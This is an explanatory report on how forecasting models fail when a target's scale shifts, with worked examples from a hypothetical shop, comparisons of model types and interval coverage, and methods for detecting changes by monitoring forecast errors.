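# Forecasting When the Target's Scale Shifts: Model Failure, Online Change-Point Detection and Retraining

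## What a shift in the target's scale is

A forecasting model uses past data to estimate the future values of a quantity, such as a shop's daily sales or a region's electricity demand. The model learns, among other things, how large the quantity usually is. A scale shift is an abrupt change that multiplies the quantity by a roughly constant factor. Suppose a garden shop used to sell about 100 plants on a Thursday and 140 on a Saturday, and now sells 150 and 210, but none of the model's inputs reflect the change. The forecasts will stay near the old level and be too low until someone corrects them, so the shop will run short of stock and staff. After a fall in sales, the forecasts would be too high.

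Statisticians call the time at which the process behind the data changes a change point. Econometricians often call the change itself a structural break.

### The parts of a forecast

The target is the quantity to forecast. The covariates are the inputs the model uses to forecast it, such as the weekday, the price, the weather or past values of the target. Many targets repeat with a fixed period, called the season. Daily sales, for example, usually have a season of seven days. In *EVARS-GPR*, a paper on forecasting when the target's scale shifts, Haselbeck and Grimm (2021) write the target at time t as yₜ = sₜ + rₜ. The seasonal part sₜ stays close to its value one, two or more seasons earlier, and rₜ is everything else.

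A forecaster fits a model to past data, the training data, and then uses it live. Each day the covariates come in, the model produces a forecast, and the true value arrives afterwards. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, keep the two phases strictly separate. Their model trains once, on data that they assume come from an unchanged process, and then runs until it fails. People may expect a change without knowing when it will start. In the paper's example from Royal Mail, the British postal company, parcel numbers rise before every Christmas, but the rise starts on different dates in different years and at different delivery offices, and managers have to staff their shifts accordingly.

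A hypothetical shop has average daily sales of 80, 90, 100, 100, 110, 140 and 80 from Monday to Sunday, or 700 a week and 100 a day. Actual sales are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 20, independently from day to day. The model's only covariate is the weekday. After long training, it forecasts each weekday's average, and no model using only the weekday could do better.

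### Measuring the errors

In this report, the forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the other way round, so comparing two reports of "positive bias" requires checking which sign each one uses.

Bias is the average error, while accuracy depends on the size of the errors regardless of sign, so an unbiased forecast can be less accurate than a biased one. In the chapter's example, demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 is unbiased but misses by 1 every time, while a forecast that alternates with demand but is always 0.5 too low is biased and misses by only 0.5. A scale shift usually makes forecasts both biased and less accurate.

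The commonest measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/n) · Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² )

Here yₜ is the observed value, ŷₜ the forecast and n the number of forecasts. The result is in the target's units. For the shop it is 20, the standard deviation of the noise. Squaring weights large errors heavily. If one of the ten observations in the zigzag example jumps from 10 to 20, the flat forecast's mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) rises from 1 to 1.8, but its RMSE triples. A high RMSE can therefore come from one very bad day or from many moderately bad ones.

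RMSE also doesn't allow comparisons between series of different size. An average miss of 15 is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) introduced the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to allow such comparisons. MASE divides the model's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on the training data. For daily data with a weekly pattern, the naive forecast is last week's figure for the same weekday. According to *Forecast Accuracy*, in the documentation of the Yohou forecasting library, a MASE of 0.8 means the model beats the naive forecast by 20%, and a value above 1 means repeating last week would have been better. The shop's model misses by 16 on average. The naive forecast misses by 22.6, because its error includes the noise of two days, so the MASE is 0.71.

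### One Monday, every average rises by half

Starting one Monday, each weekday's average is 1.5 times its old value, while the standard deviation of the noise stays at 20. The only covariate is the weekday, so the forecasts do not change. The last two columns below show one possible first week, with noise added.

| Day | Forecast | New average | Average error | Sales in one possible week | Error that week |
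|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80 | 120 | +40 | 102 | +22 |
| Tuesday | 90 | 135 | +45 | 157 | +67 |
| Wednesday | 100 | 150 | +50 | 155 | +55 |
| Thursday | 100 | 150 | +50 | 119 | +19 |
| Friday | 110 | 165 | +55 | 179 | +69 |
| Saturday | 140 | 210 | +70 | 219 | +79 |
| Sunday | 80 | 120 | +40 | 147 | +67 |

On each day of the week, the average error is half the forecast. Over the whole week, sales exceed the forecast by an average of 50 a day, or 350 in total. The mean of the seven squared average errors is 2,593. Adding the noise variance of 400 and taking the square root gives an RMSE of 54.7, up from 20. The MASE rises from 0.71 to 2.2.

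In the sample week, the first Monday's error is 22, barely more than one standard deviation of the ordinary noise, and Thursday's is smaller. Neither error alone would be reason to suspect a shift, but all seven errors that week are positive, which would happen about once in 128 weeks without a shift.

Constant noise is a simplification. Multiplying all sales by 1.5 also multiplies their scatter, here from 20 to 30, and the RMSE becomes 59.1. At the Royal Mail office that Grundy and colleagues studied, for example, both the mean and the variance of the forecast errors rose when the Christmas peak began in 2020.

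Larger noise also makes MASE harder to interpret, because the denominator comes from the training data and stays at the old scale. With a noise standard deviation of 30, even a model with all seven new averages exactly right would have a MASE of 1.06, which makes it look worse than the naive forecast although it is still better. Hewamalage et al. warn that most error measures can break down under conditions such as non-stationarity, where a series' statistical behaviour changes over time. After a shift, it is sensible to recompute the naive forecast's error on the new data.

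### Scale shifts and their neighbours

A horticultural retailer's sales of potted plants jumped during the 2020 pandemic, a clear example of a scale shift. A server upgrade can shift the scale downward. If a machine's processor capacity doubles, the same requests use roughly half the percentage of it that they did before, at all hours of the day.

A level shift, which econometricians call a location shift, instead adds or subtracts a roughly constant amount. If the shop loses a large customer who bought 30 units every day, the averages fall to 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 110 and 50. If it had lost 30% of its sales every day, they would have fallen to 56, 63, 70, 70, 77, 98 and 56. Both changes reduce weekly sales by 210 units, and the largest difference between them, on Saturdays, is 12 units, well within the noise. A week or two of data is hardly enough to distinguish them, and whether to call a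 real event a level shift or a scale shift is partly a modelling choice. For example, *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) treats the abrupt change in electricity demand of March 2020 as a level shift.

When a new trend begins, the target keeps moving, and the errors grow for as long as the model ignores the trend. The shop, for example, might gain a few more customers every week as a nearby housing estate fills up. In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) examine UK inflation, which climbed from mid-2021 to over 9% in late 2022 while the Bank of England's forecasts missed badly. They point out that a single large error could come from an outlier, a step in the level or a break in the trend. The errors after it help to separate the three. If they return to normal,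 the first was an outlier; if they stay about equally large, the level has probably stepped; if they keep the same sign and grow, a trend break is the most likely cause.

The variance can also change while the mean stays the same. The shop's customers might switch to fewer, larger orders, so that sales still average 100 a day but vary more. The forecasts then remain unbiased, as Grundy and colleagues note, but the prediction intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability, become too narrow. An interval of 40 either side of the shop's forecast covers about 95% of days when the standard deviation is 20, but only about 68% when it is 40.

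Finally, a coach party buys 90 extra plants one Tuesday, and on Wednesday sales return to normal. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count such one-off deviations among the changes a model should adapt to. An outlier can still set off a false alarm, which is a detection when nothing has changed. Waiting for further errors before raising an alarm reduces this risk but lengthens the detection delay, the number of observations between the change point and the alarm.

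### The same weekday, a different number of sales

Machine-learning researchers file scale shifts under concept drift. The usual starting point, as in *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), is to split the joint distribution of covariates X and target y into two factors:

P(X, y) = P(X) · P(y | X)

P(X) describes how often each combination of covariates occurs, and P(y | X) describes how likely each target value is for a given combination. That survey counts a change in either factor as concept drift. A narrower definition, which fits forecasting better, counts only a change over time in P(y | X), the relation between covariates and target. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls this real drift and calls a change in P(X) alone virtual drift.

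A scale shift is real drift because the input "Thursday" used to go with sales of about 100 and now goes with about 150. Haselbeck and Grimm define their "output scale shift" the same way, as similar covariates corresponding to a different target value. A scale shift is also sudden drift, like Khan and Sadaoui's example of the pandemic's effect on consumers. Drift can be slower. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which covers forecasts of processor and memory use on servers, reports that forecast error (MASE) rose slowly on five machines, with no single day on which the model stopped working.

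Now suppose the shop stops opening on Mondays, and Monday's customers go elsewhere. Average sales per open day rise from 100 to 103.3 because Monday's sales were below average. Only the mix of weekdays has changed, so the forecasts for the other days are as accurate as before and the model needs no repair.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured how much this distinction matters, using artificial streams of 20,000 observations with a change halfway. The task was classification, and the scores are the share of correct answers. When only the covariates moved, a model that was never retrained scored 0.894, while retraining after each alarm gave 0.896 and required 2,000 newly labelled observations. When the rule linking covariates to labels changed, retraining raised the score from 0.867 to 0.917 on one type of stream and from 0.604 to 0.862 on another. The labelling requirement is less relevant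 to sales forecasting, where the till records the true value every evening. The difference in benefit between the two kinds of change is more relevant, but new covariate values can also cause errors if they lie outside the range of the training data. A sales model with temperature as a covariate may do badly in the first real heatwave even though the way customers respond to heat has not changed.

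Whether an event counts as a scale shift depends on which covariates the model has. If the shop's extra sales come from extra visitors, and the model has a count of visitors as an input, then the count rises with the sales and the learned relation still holds. Without the count, the same event is concept drift. Haselbeck and Grimm expect features to capture some of the influences on a target, but probably not all. Past sales, used as a covariate, give the model some of the missing information a day or a week late, and how much that improves the forecasts depends on the kind of model.

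A forecaster can respond to a shift in three ways. Rescaling multiplies the forecasts or the past data by a scaling factor. This factor is the estimated ratio of the target's new scale to its old one, which is 1.5 in the shop example. Retraining refits the model's parameters on a chosen set of data, which usually includes observations from after the change. Detecting and then adapting means running an online change-point detector, which tests for a change as each new observation arrives, and rescaling or retraining only when the detector raises an alarm.

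## Judging how a given model will fail

After the same shift, some models' forecasts stay wrong by the full amount, others recover most of the lost accuracy within a day, and regression trees recover only up to a limit. A forecaster can predict most of this from the model's covariates and how it turns them into a forecast.

### Regressions on calendar covariates

The shop's model, whose only input is the weekday, keeps forecasting 140 units for every Saturday. Its average error is the same 70 units on the hundredth Saturday after the shift as on the first, and the weekly shortfall of 350 units adds up to about 18,200 over a year.

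Adding the month or public holidays as covariates doesn't help, because these inputs look the same before and after the shift. A linear trend continues the old slope. Modelling the logarithm of sales doesn't help either, because multiplying sales by 1.5 adds 0.41 to their logarithm, and the averages fitted before the shift don't include that increase.

Adding a step dummy, a covariate that is 0 before the change and 1 after it, would remove the problem. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) shows that a model with such a dummy can keep the same parameters throughout. But the forecaster has to know when the change happened and needs some later data to estimate its size, so the dummy can only correct forecasts made after those data arrive.

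### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model uses the target's own past values as covariates. The simplest version is

ŷₜ₊₁ = μ + φ(yₜ − μ)

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's value as μ + φ(y − μ), where y is today's value, μ is the target's mean in the training data, and φ is the fraction of today's deviation from μ carried over to the forecast. If the level of a target with no weekly pattern jumps by d, the average error is d on the first day and d(1 − φ) on every later day. For example, with μ = 100, φ = 0.8 and d = 50, the forecast on the first day is still 100, so the average error is 50. On the second day the forecast is 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 140, and the error falls to 10. It stays at 10 because each later observation is also 50 above the old mean.

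| Average error after a level shift of 50 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 8 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar regression | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Autoregression, φ = 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential smoothing, weight 0.2 | 50 | 40 | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| Yesterday's value | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and adjusts it by a fixed fraction of each new error, a fifth in this case. It recovers more slowly than the autoregression, but it recovers completely, which the autoregression does not. A forecast that repeats yesterday's value recovers at once, but when the level is stable, each of its errors contains two days' noise instead of one. With noise like the shop's, this raises the RMSE from 20 to 28.3.

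The recovery is much weaker for forecasts further ahead. At h days ahead, the forecast carries over only φʰ of the deviation, which leaves an error of d(1 − φʰ). With φ = 0.8, the error is 18 at two days and 39.5 at seven. A shop that orders stock a week ahead would gain little from the autoregressive term.

A scale shift in a series with a weekly pattern makes the errors uneven. Suppose the shop forecasts each day's sales as that weekday's past average plus 0.8 times the previous day's deviation from its own weekday average. After average sales rise by half, the errors from the second day on still average 10, but they range from +26 on Saturdays to −16 on Sundays. Saturday's sales exceed their old average by 70, so the model adds 56 to Sunday's forecast, but Sunday's sales have risen by only 40. The forecast for the weekly total is nearly right, yet the shop runs out of stock every Saturday.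 Using the deviation from seven days earlier would avoid this, and each weekday's error would settle at a fifth of its first-week size.

An autoregressive model adapts quickly only if deviations tended to persist in its training data; otherwise its fitted φ will be small. In the shop described, the noise is independent from day to day, so a good day doesn't help predict the next. The fitted φ would be close to zero, and the forecasts would stay at the old scale, much as the calendar regression's do.

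An earlier shift in the training data has the same effect as persistence. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, explain that if a model does not account for such a shift, the estimated coefficient moves towards one, and at exactly one the forecast no longer depends on the old mean. They fitted a first-order autoregression to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, including the lockdowns. The model fitted those two years very poorly, but its one-month forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were good. Adding dummies for the lockdown months produced a close fit but bad forecasts. They acknowledge that overfitting or bad luck may have contributed to the bad forecasts, but a close fit to the training data is evidently weak evidence that a model will cope with a shift.

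### Equilibrium correction and the sources of forecast error

Many econometric models forecast the change in a variable partly from its distance to a long-run average. Suppose the pump price of diesel has usually stood 60 pence above the wholesale price. When the gap differs from 60 pence, the pump price moves to close a fifth of the difference each week. Then a new tax raises the normal gap to 70 pence. The model treats the extra 10 pence as temporary and forecasts a fall of 2 pence. The price doesn't fall, so the model forecasts the same fall again the next week.

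Econometricians call these equilibrium-correction models. The autoregression above is one too, since φ = 0.8 amounts to closing a fifth of the distance to the old mean each day. Clements and Hendry write the general form as

Δxₜ = γ + α(β′xₜ₋₁ − μ) + noise

where Δxₜ is the change in the variables, γ their average growth, β′x the combination of variables that stays near a long-run mean μ, and α the speed of correction. If μ moves to μ*, the average forecast error is −α(μ* − μ) in the next period and exactly the same in the period after that. In this derivation the model is correct before the shift and its parameters are known exactly, so a better specification or more training data would not have helped. The variables also move gradually towards the new mean. With φ = 0.8 and a shift of 50, the target averages 110, then 118, then 124.4, and the errors are 10 from the first day on. When the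 target jumps at once, as in the table, the first error is 50 and the rest are 10.

Clements and Hendry divide forecast errors into seven sources to find out which problems can cause persistent errors like these. The examples in the table are not theirs.

| Source of error | Example | Does it bias the forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean or trend after training | Average sales rise from 100 to 150 | Yes |
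| Change in the dynamics after training | Busy days no longer tend to follow busy days | Only if the mean moves too |
| Wrong mean or trend in the fitted model | The model averages across an old step in sales | Yes |
| Wrong dynamics in the fitted model | One past value where two matter | Often not |
| Errors in the data, especially the latest | One till is missing from yesterday's total | Possibly |
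| Uncertainty in the estimated parameters | Weekday averages from only ten weeks | Usually not |
| Unpredictable noise | Ordinary daily scatter | No |

They give most weight to whether a source of error has a nonzero average, because only then does it produce a run of errors in one direction. A forecaster can usually find a wrong mean in the fitted model by testing it on the training data, but no test on past data can detect a change that hasn't happened yet. They therefore call unanticipated location shifts the "key culprit" in systematic forecast failure. Fortunately, the shifts that do the most damage are also the easiest to detect afterwards by monitoring the forecast errors.

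The conclusion follows partly from the assumptions that the model has captured every earlier shift and that the data are accurate, since little except a location shift can then give errors with a non-zero average. How often such shifts cause forecasts to fail in practice is an empirical question. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) reports breaks in forecast accuracy for wholesale electricity prices in five European countries around the price surge of 2021, which fits the theory. But a surge raises the variance of prices as well as their level, and either could have made the forecasts worse.

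The distinction between the first two rows of the table is also less clear than it looks. A first-order autoregression with intercept c has a mean of c/(1 − φ), so with c = 20, raising φ from 0.8 to 0.85 raises the mean from 100 to 133. Castle and colleagues call this an induced shift and extend the taxonomy to cover it. Their version implies no systematic errors if φ changes but the mean does not, which gives a way to test the theory.

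A scale shift is also a location shift whenever the target's mean is not zero. Daily share returns have a mean close to zero, so doubling their scale changes little except their variance. Sales and electricity demand have means far from zero, so bias is the main problem when their scale shifts.

### Regression trees and their ceiling

A regression tree sorts the training data with a series of yes-or-no questions about the covariates, such as whether sales a week ago exceeded 120. Each final group, called a leaf, has a single forecast, usually the average of the training targets in it. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. So whatever the inputs, the forecast ŷ is at most M, the largest target in the training data. If the true value A is larger than M, and g = A/M, then the error as a share of the true value is

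(A − ŷ)/A ≥ (A − M)/A = 1 − 1/g

On the shop's Saturdays, A = 210 and M = 140, so g = 1.5 and the floor on the tree's error is a third of sales, or 70 units. The calendar regression misses by the same amount, but the tree cannot forecast more than 140 even if last Saturday's sales of 210 are among its covariates. On Mondays, when the new average of 120 is below the ceiling, the tree could be about right. On Fridays, when the new average is 165, it would miss by at least 15%.

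Treating 140 as the maximum ignores the noise. In two years of data, the best single Saturday would probably be near 190, which lowers the strict floor to about 10%. But a leaf usually averages many Saturdays, so the highest forecast in practice would be between 140 and 190. A tree also can't forecast below its smallest training target. If every average halved, Sunday's would be 40, and a tree whose smallest training target was 80 would forecast at least double that average.

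Most forecasters who use trees use gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. März and Rasul (2024), in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*, point out that standard versions forecast poorly beyond the range of their training data, and give the example of a shop that expects record sales from a new campaign. The exact upper bound derived above does not apply to a sum of trees, but in practice an extreme input falls into the outermost leaf of every tree, and the total stays near the largest values in the training data.

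Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, measured how much this harms forecasts of the total of many series, rather than forecasts of a series that shifts over time. For each of five panels (collections of series, such as the monthly spending of each customer), they trained one boosted model on all the individual series, with unscaled past values as covariates. They then used it to forecast the total of all the series, which is far larger than any target in the training data.

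| Panel | Total ÷ model's highest forecast | Error in forecasting the total |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated buyers | 14.5 | 93.3% |
| Visitor nights in Australia | 17.2 | 96.2% |
| Field-service marketplace | 42.7 | 97.8% |
| UK online retailer | 45.5 | 97.6% |
| Walmart sales (the M5 competition data) | 488 | 99.8% |

At the marketplace, which employs both authors, the forecasts of total spending were 30 to 50 times too low. On the Walmart data, they were up to 496 times too low. The marketplace total was only about 8 times the largest buyer's spending, which implies an error of at least 87.5%. The actual error was larger because each leaf predicts the average of its training targets, so the highest forecast was well below the highest training target.

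Islam and Mohammed also used simulated data to test scale shifts closer to ordinary size, varying the ratio of the total to the largest training series between about 1 and 10. At a ratio of 1.15, the floor is 13%, but the model lost 34% of the total. At a ratio of 2, the floor is 50% and the model lost 59%. None of the 48 models in this experiment produced a forecast above its largest training target, and the closest reached 95% of it.

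The usual adjustments did little. The model failed with training windows of 36 to 120 months, and it still failed when given each series' identity, more past values, or deeper and more numerous trees. Training only on the largest tenth of the series left errors of 92% to 100%. A loss function designed for sales with many zeros made no difference on its own, and using a separate model for each forecast horizon still failed on the total. Including the totals themselves in the training data cut the error from 96% to 14% on the Australian panel, but only from 99.7% to 69% on the Walmart panel, which had one grand total and 30,490 other series. LightGBM, a popular boosting library, has an option that fits a straight line in each leaf, which in principle removes the ceiling. With that option, errors ranged from 12% to 70% under squared-error training, depending partly on the random seed, and stayed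 at 99.9% under absolute-error training. Dividing each series by its own average before training, a standard correction, prevented the collapse on every panel where it was tested.

A tree fitted before the shift has the same ceiling whether the large value comes from adding up series or from a rise in one of them over time. Shifts in time rarely produce the enormous multiples seen when series are added up, because few targets grow fifty-fold overnight. Some of the adjustments that failed for added-up series also fail here. A longer history raises the ceiling only if the target was once as large as it is now, and deeper trees don't raise it at all. Retraining after a shift in time does bring larger values into the training data, which the marketplace could not get from its individual buyers. However, the Walmart result suggests that a few new observations may have little influence among many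 old ones.

Neural networks have no such ceiling, but they can fail as badly outside their training range. Islam and Mohammed trained DeepAR, a neural forecasting model that normally divides each series by its own average, with and without that scaling. The error on the simulated total was 4% to 9% with scaling and 100% without it, because the unscaled model's forecast was close to zero for every random seed.

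### Prediction intervals

A shift also lowers the coverage of prediction intervals, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, and much of the loss comes from the intervals being in the wrong place. If the shop's averages rise by half while the noise stays at 20, the coverage of its 95% intervals, which extend 40 units either side of the forecast, drops to 33% over the week and to 7% on Saturdays, and stays there until the forecasts change. With the autoregression and the level shift of 50, a remaining bias of 10 would lower coverage only to about 93%, assuming the same noise and interval width.

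*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) examines electricity prices in Australia, where the market moved to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. Li set a 90% interval from the sizes of forecast errors before that date and held it fixed. It covered 51.5% of outcomes over the next 400 days, a period that includes the energy-price surge of 2022, so the new rule may not have caused the whole drop in coverage. Coverage fell less after smaller breaks. After a market reform in Texas in December 2025, two methods that keep adjusting the interval's width covered 89% and 90% of days.

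The effect of a shift in scale can depend heavily on the model, as it did for European gas prices. *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks* (Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann, 2024) tested seven models with 90% intervals on Dutch prices. The standard deviation of daily price changes rose from 0.45 before July 2021 to 11.5 afterwards. Four of the models are shown here, with average interval widths in euros per megawatt-hour.

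| Model | Coverage, June 2021 to January 2022 | Width | Coverage, October 2022 to January 2023 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a neural network with memory | 27% | 15.8 | 90% | 36.2 |
| t-copula time-series model | 58% | 10.7 | 83% | 25.1 |
| Autoregressive model with changing volatility | 84% | 14.8 | 88% | 27.1 |
| Best simple neural network | 91% | 22.1 | 98% | 61.6 |

The third model widens its interval after every large error, which helps to explain why it did well with so few parameters. The LSTM's intervals were wider than that model's and still covered only 27%, so they must have been badly placed. When Schlueter and colleagues inserted an approximate copy of the later price peak into its training data, the LSTM did about as well as the other networks, so it had apparently lacked examples of high prices. Schlueter and colleagues also conclude that most models' intervals were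 too wide once the market had calmed down. That is clear for the best simple network, but the other six covered 90% or less in the later period, which lasted only 60 trading days. The networks were refitted every ten days, so a model that was never updated might have done worse.

Refitting does not restore coverage if the model misspecifies how the change unfolds. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) forecasts how far ahead Airbnb guests booked between July 2020 and January 2021, refitting before each monthly forecast. The 80% intervals covered 54% of outcomes with no term for the pandemic, 66% with a step dummy, and 80% with a term for a gradual change. Forecasts three months ahead did worse, with 39% coverage for the model without a pandemic term. The data are shares of bookings, so they contain no scale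 shift. There were only 28 one-month forecasts, but the three models ranked in the same order in all four regions of the world.

### A checklist for a deployed model

1. List the covariates that would change if the target's scale changed. If there are none, expect the full error to last until someone corrects the model.

2. Take a copy of recent data, multiply the last few weeks of the target by 1.5, recompute any covariates built from past values, and run the model without refitting it. Divide the rise in the forecast by the rise that would have been correct. A result near 0 means the forecasts will stay at the old scale, and a result near 1 means they will adapt fully. Repeat this for every horizon in use, and with a factor below one.

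3. For a linear autoregressive model, add up the coefficients on past values. One minus the sum is the share of a level shift that one-step forecasts will go on missing.

4. For trees, divide the largest value the model may have to forecast by the largest target in its training data. Islam and Mohammed treat any ratio above one as a warning. Then look at the highest forecast in the test with rescaled data, because the practical ceiling may be lower than the largest target.

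5. For a neural network, including a pretrained one, find out whether it divides each series by its own recent level, and confirm with the rescaled data that the forecasts really do follow.

6. Count how many of the rescaled outcomes fall inside the prediction intervals, separately for each weekday or season. If coverage is poor, check whether the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, since widening them does nothing about a biased forecast.

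## Choosing what to monitor

An online change-point detector needs a series that is steady before a shift and clearly different after it. A forecaster can give it the target itself, the model's forecast errors or summary statistics of the target. The choice affects how soon the detector raises an alarm, and some shifts that are obvious in one series hardly show in another.

### The target, after seasonal differencing

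The shop's raw sales are a poor signal to monitor because they vary with the day of the week. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever a day's sales differ by more than 50 from the overall average of 100. Saturdays average 140 with a standard deviation of 20, so nearly a third of ordinary Saturdays would trigger it. Raising the upper limit to 187 would cut this to 1% of Saturdays, but Mondays average only 120 even after the 50% rise, so they would almost never reach the limit. Averaging over whole weeks helps with a weekly pattern but not with a yearly one, such as a garden shop's spring rush, which lasts for weeks and looks like a shift every year.

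Haselbeck and Grimm, who monitor the target, remove the season by seasonal differencing:

zₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ

Here m is the length of the season. For the shop, m is 7, so the detector receives this Saturday's sales minus last Saturday's. Without a shift, the difference averages zero on every day of the week. Calculating it doesn't require a forecasting model.

The drawback is that last week's sales soon contain the shift too. Suppose average sales rise by half for three weeks and then return to normal:

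| Average per day | Week before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Seasonal difference | 0 | +50 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Error of the weekday model | 0 | +50 | +50 | +50 | 0 | 0 |

The two changes in sales produce four changes in the week-over-week differences, because the end of the shift's first week and the end of the first normal week also look like change points. A single odd day also appears twice. The coach party that bought 90 extra plants one Tuesday gives a difference of +90 that day and −90 a week later.

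The differences are also noisier, with a standard deviation of 28.3 instead of 20. As a rough guide, suppose a detector detects a change once the average signal reaches three standard errors. It would detect a lasting rise of 50 a day in about two days using the forecast errors and three using the differences. A rise of 10 a day would take 36 days to detect using the forecast errors. The detector would probably miss that rise using the differences, because they return to zero after seven days. By this rule, a detector using the differences would usually catch only rises of about a third or more.

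Differencing the logarithms of sales makes the step the same size on every weekday, which suits a scale shift, but the signal still lasts only one season. Subtracting each weekday's average in the training data, instead of last week's sales, makes the signal last longer. Those averages are the forecasts of the shop's model, so the result is the model's forecast error.

### Forecast errors

Grundy and colleagues make the general case for monitoring forecast errors. They assume that the model's average error is a constant b, ideally zero, before the change and b + Δ after it, where Δ is not zero and does not fade. The model can then be a regression, a neural network or a manager's judgement, because the detector uses only the errors.

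Under these assumptions, a change in the target's mean has to appear in the errors. The forecast follows the change only partly or not at all, and whatever it fails to follow is Δ. A change in variance appears too, since no forecast can remove unpredictable noise. To detect it, Grundy and colleagues monitor the squared errors, (eₜ − b)², whose average rises by

(new variance − old variance) + Δ²

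If the shop's averages rise by half and the standard deviation of the noise grows from 20 to 30, the mean squared error rises from 400 to 3,493. Bias accounts for 2,593 of the increase and noise for 500. If customers instead switch to fewer, larger orders, only the noise term changes, so the squared errors rise while the average error stays at zero. Squaring removes the sign, so a forecaster needs the ordinary errors to see whether sales rose or fell.

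A scale shift in seasonal data doesn't fit the second assumption exactly. The shop's errors are larger on busy days, so Δ isn't constant. Dividing each error by its forecast removes this variation.

The main alternative to monitoring forecast errors is to fit one model before each candidate change point and another after it, then test whether the pair fits better than a single model. The second model needs at least as many observations as it has parameters. For the shop, that means a full week after the change, and each new weekday average is then based on only one day's sales. For daily data with a yearly pattern, it means a year. Each new observation also adds a candidate change point, which increases computing time. When the detector monitors forecast errors, the existing model has already removed the pattern, so the detector has to estimate only one average. After one week, that average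 is 50 with a standard error of 7.6. A test that allowed only a common scaling factor to change would need less data than a full second model, but it would be similar to monitoring the errors.

#### The simulations

Grundy and colleagues simulated each scenario 1,000 times, with 300 training observations and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. They applied CUSUM, a detector based on running sums, to the raw data and to the errors of two models, including an ARMA model (an autoregression that also uses its own past errors). When the mean of a seasonal series shifted, CUSUM detected the change far more reliably and quickly from the ARMA errors than from the raw data. When a trend began, it almost always detected the change from either, but did so earlier from the errors. Monitoring the errors also worked better when the dependence between successive values changed, and fewer than 7.5% of runs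 in that scenario gave an alarm before the change.

The comparison put the raw series at a disadvantage, though, because the detector treated its seasonal swings as noise. In the test with a mean shift, the seasonal pattern had a height of 10, while the shifts ranged from 0.5 to 2.5. Seasonal differencing would have removed the swings, but the simulations didn't include it, so they don't show how much better it is to monitor forecast errors than a properly prepared target.

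In a smaller example without seasonality, the detector found a mean shift after 19 observations. Low values tended to follow high ones in that series, which had an autoregressive coefficient of −0.8. The model therefore forecast a drop after each high value, and when the level stayed high, its errors moved by about 1.5 times the shift. Sales and electricity demand more often have positive coefficients, which make the change in the errors smaller and so give the detector less to work with.

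#### Parcels and gallstones

To detect the Christmas peak at a Royal Mail office, Grundy and colleagues used the daily forecast errors from July to October 2020 as the baseline. Monitoring began on 1 November, and the detectors on the errors and the squared errors both raised an alarm on 2 December. The detection delay is unknown because no independent record gives the day the peak began. Royal Mail supplied only the errors, without the parcel numbers or the forecasts, so the case shows that the method can run on very little information.

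The hospital case allows a better check. The target was the monthly share of emergency admissions related to gallstones at a group of English hospitals. An earlier study of the complete data had found a change in the trend in 2017. Grundy and colleagues fitted a seasonal autoregression to the data up to 2013, used 36 months of errors as the baseline and began monitoring in 2016. The squared errors raised an alarm two months after the known change, in May 2017, and the ordinary errors after four. They calculated that fitting a new model with a yearly pattern would have taken at least 24 months of new data. That difference is large enough to matter, although this is only one series and they didn't run a detector that fits a new model.

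Common tests for forecast breakdowns put so much weight on avoiding false alarms that they have little power in small samples, as Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) point out in the Bank of England working paper *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*. A central bank with quarterly forecasts gets only four new errors a year, and missing a break may do it more harm than investigating a false alarm.

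### Models that adapt, and models that never fitted

Once a model has fully adapted to a level shift, its forecast errors no longer show the shift. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 adapts by itself, so a detector that hasn't raised an alarm in the first week or so probably never will. Grundy and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model that has recovered needs no repair. Squared errors are still useful, because smoothing corrects the level but not the width of the prediction intervals. In one example with exponential smoothing, monitoring them detected a rise in variance after seven observations.

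A shift is harder to detect from forecast errors when the model partly adapts to it. The autoregression with φ = 0.8 misses by 50 at first and then by 10, a bias that never goes away by itself. With noise of 20, an error of 10 takes 36 days to reach three standard errors, while an error that stayed at 50 would take two. Monitoring the target would show the full shift of 50, but it would also raise alarms for changes that the model had handled well.

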